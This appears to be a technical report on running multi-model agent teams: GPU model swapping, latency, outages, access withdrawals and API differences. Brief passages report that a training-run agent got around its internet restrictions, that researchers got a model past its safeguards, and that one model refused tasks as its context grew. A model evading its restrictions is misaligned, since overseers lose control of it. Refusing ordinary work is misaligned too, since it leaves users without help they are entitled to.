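An operator can buy less GPU memory by keeping model weights in the server's main memory and copying a model to the GPU when an agent calls it. *JointServe* (Hu, 2026) measured how long this takes on an A800, an Nvidia GPU with 80 GB of memory and a link to main memory that carries about 24 GB per second. The default reload path of a common serving engine took 67.76 seconds to load a model with 7 billion parameters (15.2 GB), including 43.31 seconds to read the file from disk and 24.45 seconds to move it from main memory to the GPU. Most of those 24.45 seconds must be overhead, since the copy takes only 0.63 seconds at full bandwidth.

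Copying a 64 GB model onto the GPU would take 2.7 seconds at full bandwidth. If a team makes 12 calls that rotate among three such models and the GPU has room for only one, copying adds 32 seconds to the job.

When switching models, the software may also discard a model's KV cache to make room, and the model then has to repeat prefill on its next turn. Repeating prefill took 2.64 seconds with 27,500 tokens of context, the median in recorded SWE-bench sessions. Copying a saved cache back from main memory took 0.05 seconds.

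JointServe, the system that Hu built, reduces both delays in four ways:

- It keeps the first few layers of each model on the GPU, so prefill can begin on these while the rest arrive.
- It watches the planner's output. A planner that calls another model as a tool writes that model's name before the details of the request, so copying can begin while the planner is still writing.
- It saves KV caches to main memory when it needs their space.
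- It decides what stays on the GPU by comparing groups of layers and caches on one scale, p × c ÷ s, where p is the probability that the item will be needed soon, c is the time it would take to restore, and s is its size.

When the first layers of a 7B model were already loaded, copying the rest took 0.14 seconds. In the SWE-bench sessions, 98% of the pauses in which an agent waited for a tool were long enough to copy the remaining layers, but only 28% were long enough to copy the whole model.

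Hu tested the system on artificial agent sessions with five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and capped the GPU's memory at 32 GB. The median session took 516 seconds, 21.7% less than with the best system that swapped whole models. Switching off the saved caches lengthened sessions by 53.8%, and switching off the resident layers by 18%. Saving the caches is therefore the better choice for an operator who can add only one of these features at first.

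Hu compressed all five models to 4 bits per weight, which shrank them to 21.1 GB in total, and kept them all loaded. This much simpler remedy did almost as well, with a median session time of 537 seconds. Compression can reduce accuracy in maths and code, and work runs much more slowly once even the compressed models no longer fit in memory. With a cap of 16 GB, the compressed models needed 34,909 seconds for a workload that JointServe finished in 758.

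In tests on recorded agent work, JointServe's gain depended on how often the models changed. It cut the time for SWE-bench sessions by 49.1% and reduced the number of model swaps per run from 478 to 2. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, it cut the time by only 5.2%, because the swaps could happen while a user was thinking. At $2 per GPU-hour, Hu puts the cost of 1,000 sessions at $10.30 with JointServe, against $14.67 with the strongest baseline.

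The gains also shrink when each model nearly fills the GPU, as in the example of three 32B models. JointServe cut the median session time from 978 to 343 seconds with 14B models, but only from 1,962 to 1,514 seconds with 32B models.

A 70B model takes 140 GB at 16 bits, which exceeds the 72 GB of GPU memory available, so systems that load whole models cannot run it. JointServe runs it by keeping 23 of its layers (42 GB) on the GPU and streaming in the others. But generating each token uses every layer, so even if weights filled all 72 GB, the other 68 GB would have to cross the link to the GPU at each step. At 24 GB per second, that takes 2.8 seconds. A batch of requests can share each step, but this would still be very slow for a person waiting for an answer.

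### Sharing GPUs among many models

Other systems start from a different problem, that of a provider with dozens of models and uneven demand for them.

Serving engines normally reserve a fixed block of GPU memory for KV caches when they start, and hold it even when no requests arrive. Prism (Yu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) instead gives each engine a large range of virtual addresses and attaches physical memory to them in 2 MB pieces as the engine needs it. When demand for one model falls, the other models on the GPU can use the freed memory. If a model stays idle and the others need more room, Prism moves its weights to main memory. It can reload a model of up to 8 billion parameters within 0.7 seconds by copying different parts of the weights through several GPUs at once and then gathering them on one.

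*WarmServe* (Lou, Qi and colleagues, 2026) loads models onto GPUs before requests arrive. It predicts each model's peak load for the next five minutes from the same five minutes on the previous seven days, and corrects the prediction using its most recent errors. On one record of Microsoft Azure traffic, the predictions were off by 7.3% on average. WarmServe puts the weights of several models on one idle GPU. If requests for one of them surge, WarmServe drops the others and gives that model the whole GPU. A 7B model loaded this way produced its first token after 0.32 seconds, compared with 25.30 seconds when its weights were still in main memory and 0.05 seconds when it was already running.

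MSched works at the operating-system level, below the serving software. When programs need more GPU memory than is available, the usual fallback is demand paging, in which the GPU stops and waits whenever it needs data that isn't in its memory. In *Towards Fully-fledged GPU Multitasking via Proactive Memory Scheduling*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that each stop on a desktop GPU, the RTX 5080, took about 32 microseconds, of which little more than one was spent moving data. When they ran a 14.8 GB coding agent and an 8.5 GB chatbot together on this 16 GB card, paging slowed the agent by a factor of 113 and the chatbot by a factor of 135.

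Programs queue their GPU commands before the GPU runs them, so MSched can predict which memory each command will touch, mostly from the command's arguments. It loads that memory in one transfer when the program's turn begins, and makes room by removing the data whose next use is furthest away. With MSched, the chatbot answered 47 times faster than with paging, which suggests that it was still nearly three times slower than when running alone.

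Aegaeon (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) schedules work token by token, so a GPU can switch models partway through an answer instead of waiting for the answer to finish. Yu and colleagues, who built a rival system called Prism, object that Aegaeon has to keep duplicate copies of weights.

| System | Hardware and workload | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prism | Up to 32 H100s, 58 models (43 of them with 1 to 3 billion parameters), recorded public traffic | MuxServe++, which ties each model to fixed GPUs | About 16 GPUs instead of 32 to deliver nearly 99% of first tokens on time |
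| WarmServe | 16 GPUs, four Llama 2 models, recorded Azure traffic | ServerlessLLM, changed to leave stopped models in GPU memory | Wait for the first token, at the 99th percentile, up to 50.8 times shorter |
| WarmServe | The same | MuxServe | Up to 2.5 times as many requests |
| MSched | One H20 (96 GB), up to five copies of Qwen3-32B at 8 bits, each with one request every 10 seconds | Nixie, which swaps whole programs | Time per output token, at the 99th percentile, up to 16 times shorter |
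| MSched | The same | The swapping built into vLLM, a serving engine | Up to 6 times shorter |
| Aegaeon | Alibaba Cloud's model marketplace, a trial of several months | The marketplace's earlier GPU use | 213 H20s instead of 1,192 |

Most of these figures come from the best of several settings. In the setting where it helped least, WarmServe shortened the 99th-percentile wait by a factor of only 1.5.

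The Aegaeon result comes from production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba Cloud says it cut Nvidia AI GPU use by 82%*. Alibaba Cloud (2025) has since put the core technology into regular use in the same marketplace, Model Studio. Yu and colleagues also report production figures for Prism from two unnamed companies. Each company sent the same live requests to two identical clusters, one with Prism and one without. With Prism, one company processed 3.89 times as many tokens per GPU, and the other earned 2.86 times as much revenue per GPU. Using the same requests makes for a good comparison, but in all three cases the developers or their customers measured their own system.

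### Which savings reach an agent team

The large savings from Aegaeon and Prism depend on having many models that few people use. Xiang and colleagues' slides show an hour of Model Studio traffic in which most of the models received little of the traffic. In one of the records that Yu and colleagues studied, the models were idle more than 70% of the time on average. A company that keeps a three-model team busy all day has no such idle time to reclaim, and these systems may even slow its models a little. When Yu and colleagues ran two models under a constant heavy load, Prism lengthened the wait for the first token by 4% and the time for each later token by 13%.

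The models in a team often pause for only seconds at a time. The planner stops while the executor works, then has to read the result and continue. Swapping whole models at that pace can do more harm than good. Yu and colleagues tested QLM, a system that swaps whole models, on recorded traffic in which two models received overlapping requests. The GPU spent more time loading models than computing.

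JointServe is the only one of these systems designed for this pattern, and its savings extend to agent teams, especially those that switch models often and have too little memory. MSched can also help, for instance when several agents share a desktop GPU. On a group of workloads that included two 8B models standing in for a team of agents on a PC, MSched completed 1.53 to 1.78 times as much work as Nixie. MSched cannot eliminate repeated copying, because an ordinary model uses all its weights for every token, and those that do not fit in memory must be copied again.

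Preloading suits a team less well. WarmServe saves memory by loading several models onto one GPU, assuming they won't all be needed at once. But when many tasks arrive together, the planner, executor and verifier are all busy, and if all three were loaded on the same GPU, starting one would remove the other two. Yu and colleagues found that models become active in groups, which they attribute partly to agent systems, so Prism tries to put models from the same group on different GPUs. A team's models therefore share GPUs better with unrelated models than with each other.

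A large operator can still save money on a rarely used model, such as a verifier, by keeping it on a GPU that also serves other models. Yu and colleagues observed that large general models, which often do the planning, stay active for long stretches, while smaller models used for checking or for tools receive short bursts of requests.

A small operator may have no other models to put there, and can call the verifier through an API instead. At the H100 price used earlier, $1.87 an hour, a GPU costs about $45 a day. If an API call to a comparable model costs 5 cents, hosting the verifier becomes cheaper above about 900 calls a day.

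## Waiting time, outages and withdrawn access

Calling the verifier through an API avoids leaving a GPU idle, but it makes the team depend on another company's servers, usage limits and contract terms. Each added provider can delay or stop a job. It can also keep the job running when another provider is unavailable, but only if the team can work without one of its models.

### How delays add up

When one call needs the result of another, their times add up. If the planner in the billing example takes 20 seconds, the executor 60 and the verifier 15, the patch takes 95 seconds. When calls run in parallel, the team waits for the slowest. If three planners take 20, 25 and 40 seconds, the executor starts after 40 seconds.

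Occasional slow calls become more of a problem as the number of calls in a task grows. Suppose each call has a 5% chance of being slow, independently of the others. A task with three calls then has a 14.3% chance (1 − 0.95³) of including at least one slow call, and a task with 12 calls has a 46% chance.

A team of agents on one model also waits for its slowest call. In the Westermo comparison, the team took about three times as long as the single agent, although both used the same model.

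A single-model team may even have a small advantage here. If calls are slow because the provider is busy, three calls sent at the same moment will tend to be slow together. In the extreme case, where either all three are slow or none is, only 5% of tasks wait. Spreading the calls over three providers makes slow calls more independent, which raises the share towards 14.3% if the team needs all three calls. A team that can do without some of its calls benefits from this independence.

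### What extra models add to the wait

Suppose three models take 10, 12 and 25 seconds to answer the same request. If they run in parallel and vote, the result takes 25 seconds because the vote waits for the slowest model, while three parallel calls to the fastest model take 10 seconds. If the calls run one after another, the mixed team takes 47 seconds, compared with 30 for a team using only the fastest model and 75 for a team using only the slowest. A mixed team can therefore be faster than a single-model team, just as it can cost less.

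Each new model also has to read the shared context before it writes anything. Suppose that takes 5 seconds without a cache and 1 second with one, which matches the largest time saving OpenAI cites for prompt caching. Two extra models then add 8 seconds to a job of 12 calls. If the models rotate so slowly that their caches expire between turns, all 12 reads take 5 seconds each and the job takes 44 seconds longer than on one model.

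Many teams reach their models through a *gateway*, a service that forwards calls to several providers through one interface. The gateway adds a network hop to every call, which takes time. Even an extra half second per call would lengthen a job of 12 ten-second calls by only 5%, so for long agent jobs the delay matters much less than the choice of model. It matters more for short calls, such as a routing decision that itself takes half a second.

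Rate limits are harder to predict. Providers cap the number of requests or tokens a customer may send per minute, and a call above the cap fails or has to wait. Suppose each of three providers allows 6 million input tokens a minute. A job that reads a 50,000-token context 12 times uses 600,000 tokens, so one model can handle 10 jobs a minute. Splitting the calls evenly among three models, one from each provider, raises that to 30. But if the executor makes nine of the 12 calls, its provider's limit holds the team to 13 jobs a minute, even though the other two providers have capacity left.

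If the providers don't count cached tokens, using three models no longer increases capacity. A single model then uses 50,000 tokens of its allowance per job, and so does each of the three, because each has to read the context once, so either team can handle 120 jobs a minute.

### Time limits, quorums and duplicate requests

A team can set a *time limit*, after which it abandons a call and tries again. It can send a *duplicate request* when an answer is late and use whichever answer arrives first. Or it can wait only for a *quorum*, acting once enough answers have arrived.

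The table compares these rules for a vote among three parallel calls. Each call takes 10 seconds, or 40 seconds in 5% of cases. The questions have two possible answers, and each model is right 80% of the time, independently of the others.

| Rule | Average time | Tasks that take over 30 seconds | Extra calls | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for all three | 14.3 s | 14.3% | none | 89.6% |
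| Abandon a call after 15 seconds and retry once | 12.4 s | 0.7% | 5% | 89.6% |
| Send a duplicate after 12 seconds | 11.8 s | 0.7% | 5% | 89.6% |
| Stop as soon as two answers agree | 11.5 s | 5.1% | none | 89.6% |
| Stop after two answers and pick at random if they differ | 10.2 s | 0.7% | none | 80.0% |

Stopping when two answers agree does not reduce accuracy, since the third vote could not change the result. Stopping after any two answers is the fastest rule, but it removes the benefit of voting because accuracy falls to 80%, the same as one model alone.

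These figures apply to calls that are slow by chance. But a model may also be slow because it is writing a long chain of reasoning for a hard question. A time limit then cuts off the calls that most need the time, and the retry takes just as long. The provider may also charge for the abandoned call.

A quorum has another weakness with a mix of models, because the same model nearly always finishes last. If the models take 10, 12 and 25 seconds, a quorum of two is complete after 12, so the team pays for the slowest model on every task but uses its answer only when the other two disagree. On the table's assumptions, that happens in 32% of tasks. If the team called the slow model only in those cases, the average time would rise from about 16 seconds to 20, and the team would save the model's fee on the other 68%.

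Quorums work for voting, but they don't help a team with separate roles, because a finished plan can't replace a missing verification. Such a team has to use time limits or duplicates instead.

A duplicate request can go to the same model or to one from another provider. The same model may still have the context in its cache, in which case the second read costs 1 cent at the prices used earlier, but both copies will be late if the provider is overloaded. Using another provider avoids the overload but costs 10 cents for a fresh read. If 5% of calls are duplicated this way, the fresh reads add an average of half a cent per call.

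Duplicating a call is safe only if the call only produces text. If two copies of the executor run a command that refunds a customer, the customer gets two refunds. The web shop's double charges probably have the same cause.

### Outages

Suppose each of three providers is up 99.5% of the time, or down about 44 hours a year, and that they fail independently. A team with one role on each provider needs all three, so it is up 0.995³, or 98.5%, of the time. It is down about 131 hours a year, three times as long as a single-model team. If the team can run on any one of the providers, it is down only when all three are, about four seconds a year.

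The same three models can therefore make a team less reliable or far more reliable, depending on *failover*, the ability to move a role to another model when its usual one is unavailable. Failover requires software that keeps the job's history as text the new model can read, and prompts and tool definitions that also suit that model.

The four-second figure depends heavily on providers failing independently. Providers can share a cloud, a network company or a gateway. When one provider fails, its customers can also move to the others, which then slow down or reject calls. The next table shows how much is lost if a tenth of each provider's downtime comes from a cause that takes them all down together.

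| What the team needs | Downtime a year, independent failures | Downtime a year, a tenth of it shared |
|---|---|---|
| One particular provider | 44 hours | 44 hours |
| All three providers | 131 hours | 122 hours |
| Any two of three | 39 minutes | 4.9 hours |
| Either of two | 13 minutes | 4.6 hours |
| Any one of three | 4 seconds | 4.4 hours |

Even if only 1% of the downtime were shared, a team with three interchangeable providers would be down for 26 minutes a year, about 400 times as long as if outages were independent. If a tenth were shared, a second provider would remove 39 of the 44 hours of downtime, and a third would remove another 11 minutes. Outages are therefore a very weak reason to add a third provider.

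If every call passes through a gateway that is up 99.9% of the time, the team is down for nearly nine hours a year even if the providers have no outages, unless it can also call them directly.

An operator can check whether two providers' outages are independent by comparing their incident histories. If each provider is up 99.5% of the time and their outages are independent, both should be down at the same time for about 13 minutes a year, so several joint outages of an hour each would point to a shared cause. The operator's own log of failed and late calls is a better record than a status page, since a provider may not report a slowdown that affects only some customers.

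A team can sometimes handle an ordinary outage without a second model. Several clouds sell the Claude models, for example, so a team can switch to the same model on another cloud and keep its prompts, losing only the cache.

### Withdrawn access in 2026

A customer can also lose access to a model while its servers are working, if a government restricts the model or the provider ends the customer's contract. These events are rarer than outages but can last much longer.

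Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for a small group of trusted partners. On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models, which required Anthropic to block access by foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Customers using it through AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry regained access soon after, according to DeepLearning.AI's article *Fable's return and fallout*.

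The suspension lasted 19 days, about as much downtime as a service with 99.5% uptime would have in ten years. Using a second cloud provider did not help, because the order applied to the model itself, as Greyhound Research analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in InfoCom's Greek report on the case, *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026). Customers could still switch to another model, including one from the same developer. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* reported that Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 kept running on Anthropic's API and on the cloud platforms.

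The government acted after Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. The order named two models, but one covering every model with that ability could have made models from several developers unavailable at once. Legal risks are therefore not fully independent across developers either.

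Fable 5 also came back with a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which Anthropic had trained to block the technique Amazon found. It flags more harmless coding and debugging requests than were flagged before, and Opus 4.8 answers the requests it blocks. A team that runs every agent on Fable 5 may therefore get some of its answers from a second model that the team never tested. The software notifies the user of the switch, and Opus 4.8 has to read the context from the start.

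OpenAI planned to remove its models from Cursor, a popular code editor, over a contract dispute. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August. Two weeks later, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed to cut off access on 12 November, giving the longest notice the contract allowed, and ruled out supplying future models. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken them.

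The cutoff would have affected people who used OpenAI's models through Cursor's contract. The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI’s models* (2026) reports that Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor, put them at about 5% of user traffic. They could have connected their own OpenAI accounts, but Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026) lists features that would not have worked that way, including autocomplete, background agents and automations. Those features are a large part of the product for someone running agents unattended. Claude would have remained available in the editor, and Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) quotes an Anthropic co-founder promising more computing capacity for it.

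Nobody lost access to the existing models. On 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new cutoff date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new agreement that OpenAI announced on 2 December. The editor, now called Grok Build, offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra, which OpenAI was still preparing when it gave notice. Clubic points out that the companies have revealed little about the deal's new safeguards, so it is hard to judge how likely another dispute is.

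OpenAI's pause in September probably did not affect customers. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the company had stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models after an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions. A pause on tool use would stop any executor if it applied to customers. But The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed training and "internal inference" on 1 October, which suggests that only the company's own use had stopped. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* said that customer-facing products were not part of its August pause, which involved fewer measures.

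### A standby model

A *standby* is a model that takes over only when the usual one is unavailable. One standby can be enough to protect a team against outages and withdrawn access. In the earlier example, using three models in every job added 18 cents in reading costs per bug, or $900 a month for 5,000 bugs. A standby needed 0.5% of the time would handle 25 of those bugs.

The right standby depends on the kind of failure.

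| Event | Same model by another route | Another model from the same developer | Another developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider's servers fail | Helps if the route uses other servers | Helps only if it runs elsewhere | Helps unless both share a cloud or gateway |
| Suspension of Fable 5 | No help | Helped | Helped |
| Planned end of OpenAI's models in Cursor | Partial help, through the user's own account | No help | Would have helped |

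A backup model from another developer covers the most cases of outage or withdrawn access. If that model is open-weight, the operator can also keep a copy of the weights and run it even after a provider stops serving it. Storing the weights costs little, and the operator can rent GPUs when needed, though the model then takes longer to start.

An untested standby may not work when it is needed. Its prompts may be out of date, the tool definitions may have changed, its rate limit may be too low for the full load, or the provider may have retired it. If the chance of such a failure is 30%, about 13 of the 44 hours of downtime a year remain. If regular tests cut the chance to 2%, about one hour remains, as long as the two providers fail independently. Testing the standby therefore reduces downtime far more than adding a third provider.

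One way to keep it working is to give it 1% of ordinary jobs, or 50 bugs a month in the example. That would expose a complete break, such as a rejected tool format, but detecting a drop of a few percentage points in its success rate takes a larger and more expensive test.

A multi-model team uses all its models daily, which is an advantage over keeping an idle standby. But each model is used only in its own role. If the planner's provider fails, the verifier's model has to take over planning with prompts that may never have been tested on it.

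For the billing example, outages alone hardly justify running several models. At 5,000 bugs a month, 44 hours of downtime a year delays about 300 bugs, and most can wait until the service returns. A 19-day suspension would delay about 3,200. If the team fixes half of its bugs and a patch is worth $20, that is $32,000 of delayed work, although the team would recover much of that value once access is restored. A business that uses the same model to answer customers live cannot catch up afterwards, so even the 44 hours may be worth guarding against.

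## Making models from different developers work in one system

The *harness*, the software that supplies each model's prompts and tools, has to pass work to a second model whether that model is a standby or a regular member of the team. The providers' APIs look similar because each accepts a list of messages and a list of tools. Their differences matter most when one model has to continue another's work.

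### One job on three APIs

Suppose the billing job has a planner on a GPT model, an executor on Claude and a verifier on Gemini. The planner reads the retry code with a tool and writes a four-step plan. The executor edits the code and runs the tests, and the verifier checks the result.

All three models use tools in the same loop, which OpenAI describes in its guide to function calling. But their messages differ, as examples in Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* and Google's *Thought signatures* show.

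| | OpenAI's chat format | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of the model's own messages | assistant | assistant | model |
| Tool request | Arguments as a string of JSON text | Arguments as a structured object | Arguments as a structured object |
| Tool result | A separate message with the role "tool" | A block inside a user message | A part inside a user message |
| Hidden reasoning during tool use | Not returned in this format; OpenAI's newer Responses API returns an encrypted item | A signed block before the tool request | A signature attached to the tool request |

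Renaming these fields is easy, but roles need more thought because they also affect a message's authority. OpenAI gives instructions in the developer or system role precedence over those in the user role, and its models treat any message in the assistant role as their own earlier output. A harness that copies another model's turns into the assistant role presents them as the new model's own work, which is a problem if the new model is supposed to verify them. The harness can instead put those turns in a user message and name the agent that wrote them.

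Anthropic offers a layer that accepts requests in OpenAI's format. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, it moves all system messages to the start of the conversation and joins them. If the harness adds the system message "the tests now pass, so write the summary" after the tenth call, Claude reads it before the bug report. The layer also doesn't support prompt caching, which would raise the reading cost of the earlier 12-call example from $0.21 to $1.20. It ignores most unsupported settings without returning an error, so a team may not notice for some time that a setting has no effect.

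The harness must also be able to parse the plan, which is usually JSON with named fields. OpenAI's strict mode ensures that a tool call's arguments fit the developer's schema, but it accepts only part of JSON Schema and rejects requests that use the rest. Anthropic's own API has a similar feature with its own limits, but the compatibility layer ignores the strict setting on tools, so a plan can arrive with a field missing. Some harnesses get structured output by forcing the model to call a particular tool, but Anthropic's *Thinking* lists Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.1 among the models that return an error for this.

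Token counts also vary, even within one model line. Willison's *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons* quotes Anthropic's estimate that the same text takes 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens on Claude Opus 4.7 as on its predecessor. OpenRouter's *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer* reports an increase of 32% to 45%, measured as the change in the ratio between Anthropic's count and OpenRouter's own. At 1.35 times, a 150,000-token history becomes 202,500 tokens and no longer fits within a 200,000-token limit.

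The limit also has to cover the model's reasoning and answer. OpenAI advises developers starting out with its reasoning models to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. If a model runs out of space while reasoning, the customer pays for the call and may get no visible text. The harness must therefore either keep the shared history within the smallest limit in the team, counted in that model's tokens, or shorten the history separately for each model.

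### Reasoning that only its provider can read

Reasoning models work through a problem in text before they answer. OpenAI and Anthropic charge for this text as output but never show it in raw form. The harness can receive an encrypted copy and send it back with the next call, so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning.

In the billing job, the planner may have ruled out two other causes, a database fault and customers submitting a form twice, before it settled on the retry logic. If the written plan mentions only the retry logic, the executor has no record of that work and may investigate both causes again.

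OpenAI's models can reuse reasoning only within one model family. GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna can read each other's reasoning, but GPT-5.5 can't read theirs. When a conversation moves to another family, the API leaves the old reasoning out.

On Anthropic's own API, Claude Fable 5.1 can read the reasoning of Opus 5.5, but not the other way round. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* mentions restrictions on moving reasoning from more advanced models to less capable ones with weaker safeguards, as a defence against people who train rival models on Claude's reasoning. This affects a common way to save money, which is to have an expensive model plan and a cheaper one carry out the plan. If Fable 5.1 plans and Opus 5.5 carries out the plan, Opus 5.5 can't read the reasoning behind it, even though both models come from Anthropic.

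Gemini 3 can reject a whole request if the history comes from another model, because it requires a signature on the first tool request in each step of the current turn and that history has none. In *zen me guan bi wei wan cheng de task*, a bug report to the developers of an app called Alma, extrastu describes a task that could not continue after a switch from Claude to Gemini, with an error about a missing signature at position 258. *Google gemini-3-api helper API response error*, a user's report, describes the same error when a site tried Gemini 3 with the writing helper in Discourse, a program for running web forums.

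Google provides a placeholder signature that skips the check. The Google Cloud version of *Thought signatures* calls it a last resort that makes the model perform worse. A harness may not need the placeholder if it begins the handover with a new user message, because Google checks only the tool requests made since the latest user message that contains ordinary text.

The simplest replacement for lost reasoning is a handover note in which the planner lists the causes it ruled out and the evidence against each. At $10 per million output tokens, a 500-token note costs half a cent. It is safer to ask for findings and evidence than for the model's internal reasoning, which several Claude models, including Opus 5.5, may refuse to reproduce in an answer.

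A single-model team also loses this reasoning if its planner and executor have separate conversations, because the planner's reasoning stays in its own conversation. Mixing models therefore causes extra loss only when it replaces one agent that changes roles, or when the models take turns in a single conversation.

### Tuning the harness for each model

Even when messages are in the right format, different models respond to them differently. *Continually improving our agent harness*, by Heule and Katz, describes how Cursor adapts its code editor to each new model. When Cursor gets early access to a model, its engineers start from the harness of the most similar existing model. They then spend weeks running tests to find where the new model gets confused, letting colleagues use it, and adjusting the prompts and tools.

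Developers train their models to use different file-editing tools. OpenAI trained its models to edit files with patches, which list the lines to remove and add, while Anthropic trained its models to use string replacement, in which the model quotes the old text and supplies the new. A model can use either tool, but it uses more reasoning tokens and makes more mistakes with the unfamiliar one. Cursor therefore gives each model the tool it was trained to use.

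Prompts differ by provider and even by model version. Heule and Katz find that OpenAI's models follow instructions more literally, while Claude handles imprecise ones better. A prompt that says "fix the retry code" might lead one executor to change only that code and another to update the tests as well. One model that Cursor tested began to refuse work as its context filled up, saying that the task seemed too big. Changing the prompt reduced the problem.

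Models also refuse different requests because their safety rules differ, and a harness can't prevent these refusals by rewording its instructions. For example, a classifier on Claude Fable 5 blocks some harmless debugging requests.

Some of this work goes out of date quickly. In late 2024 Cursor showed the model any type errors after each edit, expanded file reads that covered too few lines, and limited how many tools it could call in a turn. Cursor has since removed most of these aids because newer models don't need them.

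Heule and Katz say that a tuned model is noticeably faster and more efficient, but they publish no comparison of the same model with and without the tuning. In a related test, GitHub compared its Copilot harness, which supports more than 20 models, with Claude Code and Codex CLI, the harnesses that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. GitHub tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on five benchmarks, and each comparison used the same model, context size and reasoning effort in both harnesses.

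Copilot used fewer tokens than the developer's harness in 18 of the 20 comparisons. In the other two, which ran GPT models on SWE-bench Verified, it used 7% and 4% more. Copilot solved fewer tasks in 6 comparisons and as many or more in the other 14. GitHub attributes the differences in tasks solved to chance and calls the results equal.

This is reasonable evidence that a shared harness need not reduce quality much. However, GitHub was testing its own product, and on benchmarks with fewer than 100 tasks it reported the best of five runs. It also switched off features such as tool search to make the settings match, which may have affected one harness more than another. The test can't show whether tuning for each model is unnecessary, since that would require running Copilot with and without its model-specific settings. GitHub also measured dollars per task on one terminal benchmark, where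 most of the differences in cost were within the variation between runs.

### Switching models during a session

Cursor's users can change models mid-conversation. The editor then loads the new model's prompts and tools, but the history still contains the old model's tool calls, some of which may use tools the new model doesn't have. Cursor adds a note telling the new model that it is taking over from another one and discouraging it from using those tools.

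The new model also has to read the history without a cache. Cursor has tried summarising the conversation at the switch so that the new model has less to read, but on a complex task the summary can leave out details the model needs. For the billing bug, it might omit that a test fails only when two timeouts overlap. Heule and Katz generally recommend staying with one model for a whole conversation unless there is a reason to switch. Another option is to give the second model a separate subtask with a fresh context.

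Cursor's automatic mode doesn't follow this recommendation. In *Model changes mid-conversation in the Auto Routers*, Igor asked why it sent one message to Opus and the next to Grok. Dean, answering for Cursor, said it picks a model for each request so that it can use the best one for each step. He confirmed that the history carries over but the benefit of the cache is lost. Neither account includes data on whether choosing a better model at each step makes up for the switches.

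When a system switches back to a recent Claude model, Anthropic's API now checks that everything before a block of Claude's reasoning, including the system prompt and tool list, is the same as when Claude wrote that reasoning. If the harness replaced the system prompt or tool list for the other model, it must restore the original exactly before calling Claude again, and it must add the other model's work at the end of the history. Otherwise the API returns an error or, if the developer has chosen that option, drops the affected reasoning.

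### What a gateway takes over

Two widely used gateways are OpenRouter, a hosted service, and LiteLLM, which a team can run on its own servers. Besides forwarding calls, a gateway can translate messages, retry failed calls and keep a single record of spending. With a gateway, a small team may never need to write its own code for each API.

Some settings in one developer's API have no exact equivalent in another's. LiteLLM's *v1/messages → /responses Parameter Mapping* describes how LiteLLM converts a request in Anthropic's format into one for OpenAI. LiteLLM renames the output limit and passes the temperature through unchanged. It converts a reasoning budget in tokens into one of OpenAI's effort levels, so two different budgets may map to the same level. It keeps the text in a system prompt and ignores anything else in it.

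Caching settings can also change in transit. When LiteLLM forwards a request in Anthropic's format to another company's server, it removes the one-hour storage setting by default, because strict servers would reject it. An operator whose server accepts the setting has to turn it back on. Without it, the cache may expire before the next call if the team's models take turns slowly.

A common format may also not support everything newer models can do. OpenAI's older Chat Completions format, which many other providers imitate, doesn't support function calling with OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. A team that has standardised on that format can't run those two models as agents that call functions.

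Signatures and encrypted reasoning have to pass through every layer intact. If a layer drops a Gemini signature, the next call fails. According to a reply in the Cursor forum thread *How should reasoning content and encrypted reasoning content be passed*, returning reasoning between turns is unreliable for models that users reach with their own API keys.

A gateway doesn't write better prompts for each model, choose its editing tool or check whether its work is good enough. It also concentrates risk, because it usually holds the keys to every provider account and handles every prompt. An attacker who takes it over could read the web shop's source code and run up bills with all three providers. A single-model team's gateway exposes its code in the same way but holds only one provider's key. Setting spending limits on each key and keeping credentials for the shop's own systems out of the gateway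 both reduce the possible damage.

### Keeping several models working

Providers keep changing their APIs, which can break a working system, so anyone running several models has to follow the changes for each one. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 accepts a fixed budget for reasoning and rejects the newer adaptive setting, while Opus 5.5 accepts the adaptive setting and rejects a fixed budget. A harness that leaves the setting out avoids both errors, but then Opus 4.5 doesn't use extended reasoning and Opus 5.5 does, with the extra text billed as output. When Anthropic retires the older model, changing only the model's name in the code will either cause an error or change the bill.

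OpenAI has also changed a default. Its models before GPT-5.6 leave out reasoning from earlier turns, while the GPT-5.6 models include it unless the developer turns that off. Both changes also affect a team of agents on one model when it upgrades to a newer one.

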